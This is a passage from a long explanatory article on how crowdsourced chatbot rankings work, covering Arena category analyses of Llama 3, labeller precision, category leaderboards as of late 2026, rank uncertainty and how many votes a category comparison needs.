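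In a sample of 1,000 contests against the top three models, Llama's win rate fell as the score rose, "from a high 50% win rate to a low 40% win rate", which probably means from the high fifties to the low forties. A fall from 58% to 42%, for example, would take Llama from 56 rating points ahead to 56 behind.

Gaps between models normally widen somewhat on hard queries. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the scoring method and tests it on three pairs of models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. The higher the score, the more clearly one model in a pair outperformed the other. Easy queries hardly distinguish models, because almost any model can answer them well. If this alone explained Llama 3's results, its win rate on easy queries should have risen to about 50% and no higher. The rate was in the high fifties, so voters preferred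 its answers to those queries. The analysts noticed that these answers were friendlier and more conversational than its rivals', which may be part of the reason.

The difficulty labels have had only limited testing. Li and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo's labels for 200 queries with the majority label from three other language models and found 85.6% agreement. No people labelled the queries for this comparison. The researchers also acknowledge that their criteria may favour technical subjects. If so, Llama's fall on "hard" queries and its weakness in mathematics and code may largely be the same finding.

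The criteria also reveal little about a query's subject. Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024), in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, printed ten queries with their labels. A request for a hydroponic lettuce feed, an integral, a graphics program and a question about running an email server at home all met the same six criteria. Llama's win rate at that score therefore doesn't separate its performance on gardening from its performance on mathematics.

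### How the decision tree split the votes

To find out which criteria mattered most, the analysts fitted a decision tree. It splits the votes into two groups by a yes-or-no property, then splits each group again by the property that helps most within it, and so on. Each vote ends up in a small group defined by a combination of properties, and the tree's prediction for that vote is the group's win rate.

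At each step, the algorithm tries every property. Count a win for Llama as 1 and a loss as 0, and predict each group's own win rate for all its members. Splitting the votes reduces the average squared error of these predictions by

share with the property × share without it × (difference in win rate)².

The algorithm picks the property with the largest reduction. LMSYS mentions only "a standard decision tree algorithm", but the standard ones use this measure or something close to it. Here are two invented properties for a model that wins half its votes overall:

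| Property | Share of votes | Win rate with it | Win rate without it | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 60% | 46% | 56% | 0.0024 |
| Problem-solving | 10% | 36.5% | 51.5% | 0.0020 |

The tree would split on specificity before problem-solving because specificity divides the votes more evenly, even though problem-solving makes a larger difference, 15 percentage points compared with 10.

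In the real tree, specificity came first. The analysts concluded that this criterion divides Llama's strengths from its weaknesses most directly, and that Llama was better at open-ended tasks. That may be right, but specificity may also have come first partly because it applies to many queries. When Li, Chiang and Dunlap had a million Arena queries labelled, specificity was among the most common criteria and problem-solving among the rarest. Its position therefore doesn't show that it made the biggest difference to Llama's win rate.

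Llama won about 60% of the time on a group of open-ended, creative queries further down the tree. The analysts give "Write the first chapter of a novel" as an example. Llama did worst on queries that called for a definite answer, required reasoning and had no practical application, such as logic puzzles and mathematical word problems.

The regression of Zhong and colleagues gives each predicate a single weight, so it can't represent a property whose effect depends on other properties, but a tree can. For example, creativity can help Llama on open-ended queries and make no difference on specific ones.

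The 60% is probably somewhat too high, because the algorithm picked this group for its lopsided results and LMSYS doesn't describe any test on held-out votes. The group is also narrower than "creative writing". One of the ten labelled examples is a request for the opening of a story about a man with an iPhone who travels back to the 1930s, and the labeller counted it as specific. A novelist's detailed prompts may therefore fall on the other side of the tree's first split, where the 60% doesn't apply.

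### Duplicate queries and heavy voters

Many visitors enter the same prompts, and a few vote dozens of times. Either could have distorted Llama 3's results, so the analysts checked both.

About 9% of the queries were duplicates or near-duplicates. (The post gives this share as 6658/7327, which is the share that remained.) Dropping them removed 11% of the decisive votes, but Llama's combined win rate against the five opponents stayed at 49.6%. The largest change against any single opponent was 1.4 percentage points, and that opponent had the fewest votes.

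For the second check, LMSYS used Llama's contests with all opponents between 24 April and 1 May 2024 (the post mistakenly gives the year as 2023). That week, 7,591 people cast 12,719 votes on Llama. Most voted only once, but one person voted 65 times. The analysts calculated a win rate for each voter and averaged these rates, so that every voter counted equally. This changed Llama's win rate from 54.1% to 54.3%, counting ties as half a win, and the figure for Claude 3 Opus changed just as little.

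These checks make it unlikely that repeated queries or a few enthusiasts produced Llama's high overall rating. They are weaker evidence about the differences between categories, because LMSYS reports both checks only for overall win rates. Repeated queries could still affect the results for the easiest queries. Li, Chiang and Dunlap found that the most common queries on the site were mostly greetings, and "hello" meets none of the seven criteria, so Llama's success on the easiest queries may partly reflect a preference for how it answers greetings.

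### How much the agreement is worth

Zhong and colleagues wrote that LMSYS's "manual analysis" corroborated their result. The analysis was only partly manual, since people chose the categories and interpreted the output, but language models labelled the topics and difficulty, and an algorithm built the tree.

Both studies also used votes from Arena, possibly the same ones. If they did use the same votes, and Llama was unlucky on code in them, both studies would find a weakness on code, and their agreement would show only that both had analysed the data correctly. Even with separate votes, both studies would still depend on the tastes of Arena's voters.

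The opponents differed too. Only 24% of LMSYS's decisive votes came from contests with Opus. If Llama won 45% of the code contests against the five models together, it could still have won 50% against Opus, as long as it won about 43% against the others. So a weakness on code against the five models together doesn't establish a weakness against Opus alone, the comparison Zhong and colleagues made.

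The analysts published first, so Zhong and colleagues could have known what answer to expect. They also thank Lisa Dunlap, the first author of LMSYS's study, in their acknowledgements, and Zhong and Dunlap had written a paper together. None of this is improper, and the algorithm had no access to the blog post. But researchers choose which models to compare, how many predicates to ask for and which results to print, and a result looks more like a success when it matches what they expected.

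Using Llama 3 70B to label the topics is probably less of a problem than it sounds, because it labelled only the queries. Its labelling mistakes could still be related to its performance. If it failed to recognise a query as mathematics, it probably also answered it badly, and that loss would count under another topic. This would make Llama look better at mathematics than it was, so it can't explain the weakness that LMSYS found. Ordinary labelling errors are still a concern, because Llama 3.1 70B, a later model in the same family, had a precision of only 66.7% when it labelled creative writing in a test for LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Categories*.

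The biggest limitation is that the two studies agree on a very broad finding that many people would have guessed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) had already shown that the open model Vicuna-13B was noticeably worse than OpenAI's models at reasoning, mathematics and coding. In March 2024, LMSYS reported the same kind of gap between Llama 2 and GPT-4.

The three predicates also amount to little more than one prediction. The two technical ones overlap, and a model that does badly on them but ties overall will tend to do well on open-ended queries. An algorithm that found these obvious categories but chose the direction by tossing a coin would agree with LMSYS about half the time. Suppose a sound method would agree nine times in ten. A reader who started with even odds that the algorithm was sound or worthless should, after seeing the agreement, raise the probability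 that it is sound from 50% to 64%.

The two analyses agree less closely on details. LMSYS found Llama weak at translation, which none of the three predicates covers. Zhong's algorithm found Llama better at open-ended or thought-provoking questions, such as "Is it ever right to lie to a friend?", whereas LMSYS found it better at writing and brainstorming, such as "Write the first chapter of a novel."

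Still, the broad pattern is unlikely to come from one bad labeller or an odd list of topics, because the two studies got their categories in different ways, used different language models as labellers, and analysed the results with different statistics. An algorithm that started without any categories recovered roughly what the analysts found with categories chosen in advance, which is a reasonable test of its search and labelling. Whether Llama was really worse than Opus at technical work is a separate question, and queries from other people are better evidence on it.

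### Other queries and other judges

Scale AI's *Coding* evaluation uses different queries and judges from Arena. Programmers wrote 1,000 new queries without using public code, and three people judged each pair of answers, running the code where they could. Claude 3 Opus scored 959 and Llama 3 70B scored 871, each ±26 points. These ranges don't overlap, so the result is good independent evidence that Llama was behind Opus on code.

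In Scale's tests of other skills, Opus came first in mathematics and Llama came third in following instructions, behind two OpenAI models (SiliconANGLE, 2024). So Llama's trouble with "specific" queries may have come more from their subjects than from an inability to follow instructions.

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *WildBench*, used 1,024 difficult queries from real conversations with ChatGPT, and had GPT-4 Turbo score the answers against a checklist for each query. Their results include Gemini 1.5 Pro, another of the five opponents in LMSYS's study:

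| | Creative tasks | Information and advice | Reasoning and planning | Mathematics and data | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 54.3 | 52.3 | 50.1 | 42.1 | 44.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.1 | 52.2 | 53.7 | 48.6 | 55.2 |

The two models scored about the same on creative and information tasks, but Llama was 10.5 points behind on code. This supports LMSYS's finding that Llama was weaker on technical tasks, but not its finding that Llama was better at creative work. However, a language model grading with a checklist may score answers by different criteria than Arena's voters use.

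Lin and colleagues also report results for Llama and Opus on two sets of queries. The models almost tied on Lin and colleagues' own pairwise measure, where Llama scored 21.0 and Opus 20.1. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult Arena queries that Li and colleagues selected with the seven criteria, Llama scored 41.1 and Opus 60.4. Lin and colleagues count more than 57% of the Arena-Hard queries as coding and debugging. We would expect a large gap on Arena-Hard if Llama was weak on code, although the judge was again a language model.

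### A stronger check

In a better test of the original comparison, the researchers would choose a few categories before looking at any new votes, such as "contains code", "asks a technical question without code" and "asks for fiction", and predict which model would win in each. They would also decide how many votes to collect and what result would count against their predictions. LMSYS did part of this, since its topics and criteria existed before the study, but it derived the groups it reported from the decision tree from the votes.

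The votes would have to be new, and they should come from direct contests between the two models. People would then label the queries without seeing the answers, the models' names or the winner, because a labeller who knows the result can create a false difference between the models. Suppose each model wins half of 200 queries that clearly contain code, and half of another 40 that are borderline. A labeller who expects Llama to be bad at code might count its 20 borderline losses as code and leave out its 20 borderline wins. Llama would then have won 100 of 220 code queries, or 45%, and would seem to be about 32 rating points behind. Two people should label each query separately, so that the researchers can see how often they disagree, and settle the disagreements before anyone looks up who won.

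## Arena's category leaderboards: how queries are labelled and what the labels miss

Two people can label a few hundred queries by hand, but Arena had more than two million by late 2024, so its team had a language model label them and published a separate ranking for each category. These category leaderboards are public, so they are the quickest way to compare two models on one kind of work. Their reliability depends on the labels, and Arena has published enough figures to work out how often the labels are wrong.

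### From a checklist to a ranking

Arena defines a category with a written checklist. The one for creative writing has four criteria: the query calls for originality and imagination, involves emotional or artistic expression, asks for a distinctive perspective or an interpretation, or needs writing that goes beyond reporting facts. A query belongs to the category if it meets enough of these. When Arena introduced the category, it explained that a request for a thank-you email doesn't qualify, but a request for a humorously sarcastic one does. The category covers much more than fiction, including jokes, explanations of memes and philosophical questions.

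Arena calls its labelling procedure Label Bench. It has four steps.

1. Turn the checklist into instructions for a language model, and test them by hand.
2. Draw 2,000 to 5,000 votes at random, and have one or more strong language models label the queries. These are the reference labels. People can check some of them.
3. Give the instructions to a smaller open-weight model, and have it answer at once instead of reasoning step by step, which is faster. Compare its labels with the reference labels, and make changes until the two agree well.
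4. Have the small model label every query on the platform.

Arena then fits the ratings again, using only the votes on queries with the label. Voters, not the labeller, still decide which model is better.

### Categories that follow a rule

Arena labels some categories without using a language model. It detects a query's language with the software library Polyglot. It counts a query as long if it has more than 500 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and as short if it has fewer than five. For code, a program looks for code blocks, commands, and the names and keywords of programming languages. Rules like these take little computation and give the same result every time, but they don't account for what words mean in context, so a keyword rule might count a question about keeping a pet python as code.

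The code rule also searches the models' answers, which is a less obvious weakness. Suppose a user asks how to rename 500 photographs. One model explains which menus to use, and the other writes a short script. The script puts the vote in the code category. If voters like such scripts, the second model collects code wins on queries that never mentioned code. If both models had explained the menus, the vote would not have counted as code. The way a model tends to answer therefore affects which votes count towards its code rating. Labelling votes by the query alone avoids this problem.

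The categories also overlap. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* gives their shares of the queries for summer 2025: 37.3% were hard, 25.8% involved code, 21.0% tested instruction following, 17.8% belonged to conversations with several turns, 13.5% were long, 11.7% were creative and 6.9% were mathematical. These add up to 134%, so many queries fall into two or more categories. If a model leads on both "hard" and "code", both leads may come largely from the same votes. A reader also can't put Arena's categories straight into the weighted average from the first section, because its categories must cover every query exactly once.

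### How wrong labels shrink a difference

For creative writing, the small model was Llama 3.1 70B. Arena compared Llama's labels with those of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that did reason step by step, and reported 96.1% accuracy, 66.7% precision and 96.6% recall.

These three figures reveal how common creative queries were. Write π for their share of all queries. A recall of 96.6% means that the labeller found 0.966π and missed 0.034π. A precision of 66.7% means that it wrongly included one query for every two it correctly included, which adds errors of 0.483π. An accuracy of 96.1% means that all errors together came to 3.9% of queries. So 0.517π = 3.9%, and π is about 7.5%. For every 10,000 queries, the numbers look like this:

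| | Creative according to GPT-4o-mini | Not creative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama labelled it creative | 729 | 364 | 1,093 |
| Llama didn't | 26 | 8,881 | 8,907 |
| Total | 755 | 9,245 | 10,000 |

The high accuracy is weak evidence of good labelling, because a program that never labelled a query creative would have reached 92.5%. Precision matters more here because queries that don't belong in the category dilute any difference between the models, and a third of the category's votes came from such queries.

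Suppose that model A really wins 60% of its contests with model B on creative queries and 48% on all others. The category leaderboard mixes the two:

0.667 × 60% + 0.333 × 48% = 56%.

A's true lead on creative writing is 70 rating points, but it appears as 42. The 26 missed queries do much less harm, because if they resemble the ones the labeller found, leaving them out only removes a few votes.

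This calculation assumes that the wrongly included queries are typical of the other queries. They are probably borderline cases, such as a thank-you email with one joke in it, and A's win rate on those may be between 48% and 60%. If it were 54%, A's measured win rate would be 58%.

This kind of error affects rare categories most. Llama wrongly labelled only 4% of the non-creative queries as creative, but non-creative queries were so common that these mistakes made up a third of the category. If creative queries had been 30% of the total, the same labeller would have had a precision of 91%.

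### A second labeller, and a different standard

In 2025 the team replaced its labeller, Llama 3 70B, with DeepSeek-V3, a newer open-weight model. It also built a stricter test, in which four large models from different companies labelled each query. The reference label was "yes" if at least two of them labelled the query as belonging to the category. LMArena reported precision and recall for both labellers in four categories. The shares in the second column are calculated from these figures and the accuracies, as above.

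| Category | Share of test queries | Llama 3 precision | Llama 3 recall | DeepSeek-V3 precision | DeepSeek-V3 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 11% | 83.8% | 81.9% | 87.6% | 85.6% |
| Mathematics | 11% | 79.8% | 89.6% | 83.2% | 89.8% |
| Instruction following | 18% | 56.6% | 88.6% | 88.6% | 69.8% |
| Hard | 41% | 77.2% | 48.7% | 79.1% | 59.9% |

With a precision of 87.6%, A's true win rate of 60% would appear as 58.5%, and its lead would shrink from 70 points to 60, rather than to 42.

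The creative-writing labeller of 2024 may also have been better than its precision suggested. GPT-4o-mini labelled about 7.5% of queries as creative, while the panel of four models labelled 11%. Llama labelled 10.9% as creative in the earlier test, so the panel might have accepted some of the queries that were counted as its errors. This is only a possibility, because the samples come from different periods. Precision in both tests measures agreement with other language models, and what counts as creative writing is partly a matter of taste.

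Switching the labeller from Llama to DeepSeek halved the share of test queries labelled as instruction following, from 28% to 14%. LMArena's chart of category shares over time shows a sharp drop in instruction following, and the team attributes most of it to the new labeller. The drop implies that older queries kept their old labels, at least in that analysis, so a ranking that pooled old and new votes would have mixed two definitions of the category.

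### Queries that only look hard

The labellers did worst on the "Hard" category. It became official in May 2024 and uses the seven criteria from the study of Llama 3, such as specificity and problem-solving. Li and colleagues had Llama 3 70B apply these criteria to more than a million queries and counted a query as hard if it met at least six, which about 20% did. On the new leaderboard, Claude 3 Opus moved ahead of Llama 3 70B. The much smaller Llama 3 8B had been level with an early GPT-4 on English queries but dropped well below it on hard ones. The result for Opus and Llama 3 70B agrees with the earlier studies but isn't independent of them, because the criteria and the platform are the same.

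A query counts as hard only if it fails no more than one criterion, so a query that needs neither problem-solving nor technical accuracy can't qualify. This excludes most requests for fiction, and it excludes a request for a sonnet sequence even if few models could write one well. The "hard" leaderboard is therefore a poor guide for a novelist with difficult requests.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, raised a more general objection in 2024 in Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*. He suspected that the category held queries that "present as hard" instead of queries that are currently hard for language models. He argued that telling them apart would require a more powerful AI than anyone had. The integral among Li and colleagues' examples supports him. It met six of the seven criteria, but it is the integral of exp(−x²) over the whole real line, and a model can recite the solution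 because it is in so many textbooks. A short question that looks easy may be much harder.

The category is still useful despite Lambert's objection. Li and colleagues had found that the gap between a stronger and a weaker model grew with the number of criteria met, so the labels have some connection to difficulty. Lambert thought the harder categories were better than the overall ranking and expected a mixture of hard, mathematical and code queries to become the default, though the overall ranking was still the default in November 2026. His objection matters most when comparing two leading models, because both can probably solve most queries that merely look hard. Votes on these queries may then depend on other qualities of the answers, so a tie in the category doesn't show that the models are equally good at the hardest problems.

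Another problem is that even in 2025, the new labeller missed four in ten of the queries that the panel considered hard. Random misses would not affect the ranking, but if the labeller mainly missed hard queries in law or history because they contain few technical terms, the category would lean towards science and code.

In November 2025 Arena added a narrower category called Expert. According to Arena, it includes 5.5% of queries, while "hard" had grown to about a third. Part of the growth in "hard" since 2024 came from differences between the labelling models, since DeepSeek labelled 31% of the test queries hard and Llama labelled 26%.

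### How much the rankings differ

When Arena introduced its creative writing category in 2024, it also looked for models with uneven results, using decision trees like the one in the Llama 3 study. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model trained to reason at length, did much better than usual on mathematics and hard queries but did poorly on creative writing. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 002 was exceptionally good at creative writing and weak at code. Yi-Lightning, from the Chinese company 01.AI, handled complex queries well but was weaker at following basic instructions, unless those had a creative element.

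These were exceptions. Arena compared whole rankings by Kendall correlation, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. A correlation of 0.8 therefore means that the rankings agree on 90% of pairs. The rankings for code, mathematics and hard queries were more like one another than like the creative writing ranking, and the overall ranking was closest to the instruction following ranking. But all the correlations were fairly high, and Arena described the differences between categories as "on the smaller side, although not insignificant".

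This is a good argument for using the overall ranking to choose between a strong model and a weak one. It helps little in choosing between two models near the top, because a correlation over the whole list mostly reflects pairs that are far apart. Of the 90,951 possible pairs on the list of 22 November 2026, only 45 are between models in the top ten. If a category's ranking reversed the order of the top ten but otherwise matched the overall ranking, the correlation between the two would still be 0.999.

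### Code Arena's seven categories

The text leaderboard tests code as part of a chat. Code Arena, a separate contest on the same site, has models build working web pages and applications, with tools for editing files, running code and searching the web. In 2026 Arena divided its queries into seven categories:

- reference-based design, meaning websites or apps modelled on a known product
- brand, marketing and informational websites
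- data and analytics applications, such as dashboards
- consumer products and platforms, such as shops and booking sites
- games
- simulations
- tools for creating and editing content

The team used clustering to group more than 250,000 queries from five months by aim and structure, rather than starting from a checklist. It then refined the groups over several rounds to meet four requirements. Each category should be understandable to people, have enough examples for a reliable ranking, and differ from the others in a way that matters for models. Together, the categories should cover most of what users do. Outside researchers have also applied clustering to Arena's public votes.

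The clustering grouped queries by what users wanted, whereas Zhong's algorithm searches for groups of queries on which models differ. A category from the clustering can therefore be common and easy to recognise even if it makes no difference to which model wins.

Reference-based design is the largest category, at about 29% of queries, and simulations account for 15.3%. Categories overlap here too, so a dashboard modelled on a well-known product belongs to two of them. The boundaries are also blurred. For example, Arena lists a colour theory app with an interactive wheel under content tools, although the app seems to teach the subject at least as much as it helps anyone make something. Arena gives no precision or recall for these labels, so readers can't estimate how much mislabelling dilutes each category, as they can for creative writing.

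At the time, Arena found that GPT-5.5 was especially strong at games and simulations, while Meta's Muse Spark did best on websites and consumer products. Newer models have since overtaken both. On 4 December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led Code Arena's HTML ranking with 1,854 points, 18 ahead of the next model (Arena, 2026). It wasn't in the top 15 of the overall text ranking on 22 November, so a developer who checked only that ranking for a model to build web pages would have missed it.

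### Current leaders by category

The text leaderboard now has dozens of categories. Besides those for difficulty, code, mathematics, creative writing, instruction following, length and language, there are eight for occupations, which Arena added in November 2025:

- software and IT services
- writing, literature and language
- life, physical and social science
- entertainment, sports and media
- business, management and financial operations
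- mathematics
- law and government
- medicine and healthcare

Some of these nearly duplicate older categories, so readers have to check which one a ranking uses. "Coding" and "software and IT services" are based on different sets of votes, as are "creative writing" and "writing, literature and language". Arena has released the full history of its leaderboards as a public dataset, so anyone can check whether a model's lead in a category has lasted.

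The first section began with a tie at 1,512 between Gemini 4 Neon and Muse Wonder. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, was only 5 points behind. Their ratings on 22 November 2026 come from Arena's overall ranking and its rankings for creative writing, software and IT and mathematics:

| Model | Overall | Creative writing | Software and IT | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,512 | 1,504 | 1,541 | 1,530 |
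| Muse Wonder | 1,512 | 1,488 | 1,545 | 1,504 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 | 1,518 | 1,534 | 1,518 |

Scores can be compared only within a column, because each ranking has its own zero point. Muse Wonder's 1,545 for software and 1,488 for creative writing don't show that it is better at software than at creative writing.

The clearest contrast is between Muse Wonder and Opus 5.5. They were effectively tied overall on 18 November, with ratings of 1,511 ± 6 and 1,507 ± 6 in Arena's table with margins of error. Four days later, Opus was 30 points ahead in creative writing, enough to win about 54% of decisive votes between the two. Muse Wonder was 11 points ahead on software.

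The creative-writing ratings of 22 November came without margins of error, but these can be estimated from vote counts. In March 2026, Arena gave a margin of ±18 for a model with 1,144 votes in this category and ±9 for one with 5,602. Creative writing accounts for 16% of all votes, so Muse Wonder probably had about 2,100 there and Opus about 2,600. Their margins would then be roughly ±14 and ±13, and the margin on the difference between the two ratings about ±19. The 30-point lead is larger than that, so it is probably real, although a reader who searches many pairs and categories for a large gap will sometimes find one by chance. The 11-point software lead is too small to be convincing.

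If the current labeller is as precise as the one from 2025, correcting for dilution would raise Opus's lead in creative writing from 30 points to about 36.

The comparison also changes in other categories. In a ranking for hard English queries from the same autumn, Arena put Opus at 1,538 ± 12 and Muse Wonder at 1,527 ± 14, which isn't a clear difference. For conversations with several turns, Arena ranked Muse Wonder third with 1,525 ± 15, while Opus wasn't in the top ten, where the lowest score was 1,505. Someone who wants a single poem might reasonably choose a different model from someone who revises a draft over ten messages.

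Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, two versions of another Anthropic model, both scored 1,502 overall on 22 November, but Fable 5.2 was 33 points ahead in creative writing and Fable 5.1 was 21 points ahead in mathematics. Fable 5.2's category ratings probably rest on few votes, though, because it seems to have joined the list only that week. It wasn't in the top ten that Arena published on 18 November. Its creative-writing score fell from 1,529 on 20 November to 1,525 two days later.

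## How many votes a category difference needs

How far to trust a lead like Fable 5.2's in creative writing depends on how many votes it is based on and how many other leads someone checked before picking it out. Readers of most category rankings have to work out both numbers themselves.

In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) addressed the first problem for whole rankings. They let each model's score vary with the query, then calculated which ranks each model could hold given the uncertainty in the votes.

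### A score with a weight for each property

In their model, the score of model i on a query is

score_i = b_i + w_i1 × x_1 + w_i2 × x_2 + …

Here b_i is a base value, x_1 is 1 if the query has the first property and 0 if it doesn't, and w_i1 is model i's weight for that property. A property can also be a number, such as the length of the query. The difference between two models' scores determines the win probability, as in any Bradley–Terry model. If A's weight for code is 0.4 higher than B's, a query that contains code moves the gap between them by 0.4, or about 70 rating points, in A's favour.

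Zhong and colleagues fitted a similar regression to just one pair of models and used an algorithm to find the properties. Avelar Menendez and colleagues chose the properties beforehand and fitted their regression to many models at once.

### From uncertain scores to uncertain ranks

When models are ranked by score alone, a tiny error in one score can change several ranks. One precaution is to put an interval around each score and check which intervals overlap. Arena has ranked models this way, with each model's rank equal to one plus the number of models whose lower bounds were above that model's upper bound (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*).

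Treating two models as tied whenever their intervals overlap misses some real differences. Suppose two ratings are 16 points apart and each has a margin of ±10. The intervals overlap, but if the errors are independent, the margin on the difference is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points, so the gap is larger than its margin. Ranks depend only on differences, so Avelar Menendez and colleagues calculate intervals for the differences directly, as does *Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons* (2023).

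The intervals also have to account for the number of pairs. The usual margin of 1.96 standard errors is right for one pair, but five models make ten pairs, and the chance that at least one interval misses the true difference is much higher than 5%. The researchers therefore simulate the errors many times and record the largest one among all the pairs each time, measured in standard errors. They replace 1.96 with the value that this largest error exceeds in only 5% of simulations. If the models are equally well measured, that value would be about 2.7 for five models and 3.2 for ten.

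If the interval for A minus B lies entirely above zero, A is better than B. Counting these results gives the ranks each model can hold. A model that is worse than two of its nine rivals and better than three can hold any rank from 3 to 7. When some pairs remain undecided, the result is a partial order instead of a complete ranking. For example, if the votes on three models show only that A is better than C, A could be first or second, C could be second or third, and B could hold any rank.

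### Query length: an order that dissolves

For their first test, Avelar Menendez and colleagues used a public set of about 55,000 Arena votes and picked out five older models. The only property was the query's length in tokens. These are the ranks that each model could hold, with 95% confidence for all five at once:

| Query length in tokens | GPT-4, November 2023 | GPT-4, June 2023 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 2.1 | Vicuna-7B |
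|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 88 | 1 | 2 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 5 |
| 131 to 240 | 1 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 3–5 | 2–5 |
| 470 to 974 | 1–3 | 1–5 | 2–5 | 2–5 | 1–5 |
| Over 1,127 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 |

Nine of the ten pairs of chatbots have a clear order on short queries, but none do on very long ones. Ranking the chatbots by their best-fitting scores alone would hide this. It would also put Vicuna-7B, the weakest of the five on short queries, first on all queries above 455 tokens, including those too long for it to process. This is because the statistical model fits a straight line to each chatbot's score against query length, and Vicuna's line happened to rise fastest.

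The researchers conclude that rankings vary substantially with length. Their own intervals don't support that for these five models, because none of the differences between the slopes of the lines was distinguishable from zero, so the votes are compatible with length having no effect on the gap between any two models. The widening ranges reflect greater uncertainty about longer queries and aren't evidence that Vicuna catches up. The intervals also assume that the relationships are straight lines, so they don't account for the possibility of a curve.

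### Ten category tags: a few orders that survive

The second test used a newer set of about 140,000 votes and ten models from 2025. Its ten tags were code, creative writing, mathematics and the seven difficulty criteria from the study of Llama 3. The researchers predicted each model's rank on a query with only one of these tags. The table gives five of the models and five of the tags, with the best estimate first and the 95% range in brackets:

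| Model | Code | Creative writing | Creativity | Specificity | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 4 (1–7) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (2–9) | 3 (1–7) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 2 (1–6) | 1 (1–2) | 1 (1) | 2 (1–7) |
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 6 (1–10) | 4 (2–9) | 10 (6–10) | 1 (1–7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 (1–8) | 5 (1–8) | 7 (2–9) | 5 (2–9) | 4 (1–7) |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 10 (9–10) | 9 (6–10) | 10 (10) | 8 (2–10) | 9 (7–10) |

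The ten models and ten tags give 100 rank ranges, and 77 of them cover more than half of the possible ranks. Only two contain a single rank, with Grok-4 first on specificity and Amazon Nova Pro last on creativity. In creative writing, six of the ten models could be first. Avelar Menendez and colleagues write that Qwen-Max excels at code and mathematics, but the ranges support only the code claim, since Qwen-Max could be seventh in mathematics.

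A few contrasts between categories survive, all for two of the ten models. Qwen-Max was in the top four on code and in the bottom five on specificity. Grok-4 was first on specificity and first or second on creativity, but no higher than third on code.

But queries with a single tag are artificial, since few people ask a mathematics question that needs no problem-solving or technical accuracy. The researchers also predicted ranks for two more realistic mixtures of tags. On a complex coding query with six tags, Qwen-Max ranked between first and third, and Grok-4 was last, although it was in the middle on "code" alone. On a creative query, Grok-4 was first and Qwen-Max ranked between fourth and tenth.

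The ranges were also narrower for complex code than for creative work. The researchers suggest that there was more data on code or that preferences about it were clearer. Another possible reason is that these tags tend to occur together. As in the regression on Llama's votes, the data can then determine the sum of several weights much more precisely than any single weight.

Two features of the method make the ranges look more certain than they are. The method splits a conversation with several turns into separate votes and treats them as independent, although they come from the same person. And each range in the table of tags accounts for the nine comparisons involving one model, but not for the other models and tags. If each range is right 95% of the time, about five of the 100 will be wrong.

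### The arithmetic for one pair

A user choosing between two models can do without most of this machinery. If a model wins a share p of n independent decisive votes against its rival, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). Near 50% this is 0.5/√n, and multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin:

margin ≈ 0.98/√n.

With 100 votes, the 95% margin of error for a win rate near 50% is 9.8 percentage points, or about 69 rating points. With 1,000 votes it is 3.1 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is about 1. Halving the margin takes four times as many votes. Llama 3 70B won 51.3% of its 1,328 decisive votes against Claude 3 Opus, with a margin of 2.7 percentage points, so its true win rate could have been from about 49% to 54%. In the data-processing topic, which had 19 votes, the margin was 22 percentage points.

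Planning a comparison takes more votes than the margin suggests. If the true win rate is 55%, the margin shrinks to 5 points at 384 votes. But the observed rate will fall below 55% about half the time, so a test with 384 votes has only an even chance of finding the difference. This chance is called the test's power, and researchers usually aim for 80% or 90%. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the number of decisive votes as

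n ≈ (1.96 + z)² / (4 × (p − 0.5)²),

where z is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%.

| True win rate | Rating gap | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 | 26,300 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 55% | 35 | 785 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 70 | 196 | 263 |

These votes must all come from the category being compared. At the shares that LMArena reported for 2025, 1,328 votes would include about 340 on code and 90 on mathematics, with margins of error of about 5 and 10 percentage points. Collecting 785 mathematics votes would take more than 11,000 contests between the same two models, and languages with fewer queries would need even more. Methods that share data across similar queries can reduce the number of votes needed, but they add assumptions.

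Showing that a model does better in one category than in another is a different test, because both win rates are uncertain. Distinguishing a 55% win rate in one category from 45% in the other takes about 390 votes in each. Distinguishing 55% from 50% takes about 1,560 in each, because halving the difference quadruples the votes needed. A common mistake is to conclude that the categories differ because the model has a clear lead on code but not on fiction. With 1,000 votes on code and 100 on fiction, a model that wins 55% of both will often show a clear lead only on code.

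Lee examined 34 pairs of models in early Arena data that had at least 200 decisive votes each. Six had win rates within 10 points of 50%, and three of these would have needed more than about 500 votes for 90% power. On BigCodeArena, 41% of pairs had win rates in that range. Fixed benchmarks can also have too little data. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that 11 of 40 displayed rankings of model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard lacked enough questions for 80% power.

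Lee mainly warns that failing to find a difference doesn't show that two models are equal. A model that wins exactly half of 785 votes could still have a true win rate as high as 53.5%, a lead of 24 rating points. A reader can call two models equivalent in a category only after deciding the largest gap that wouldn't matter and checking that the whole confidence interval lies within it.

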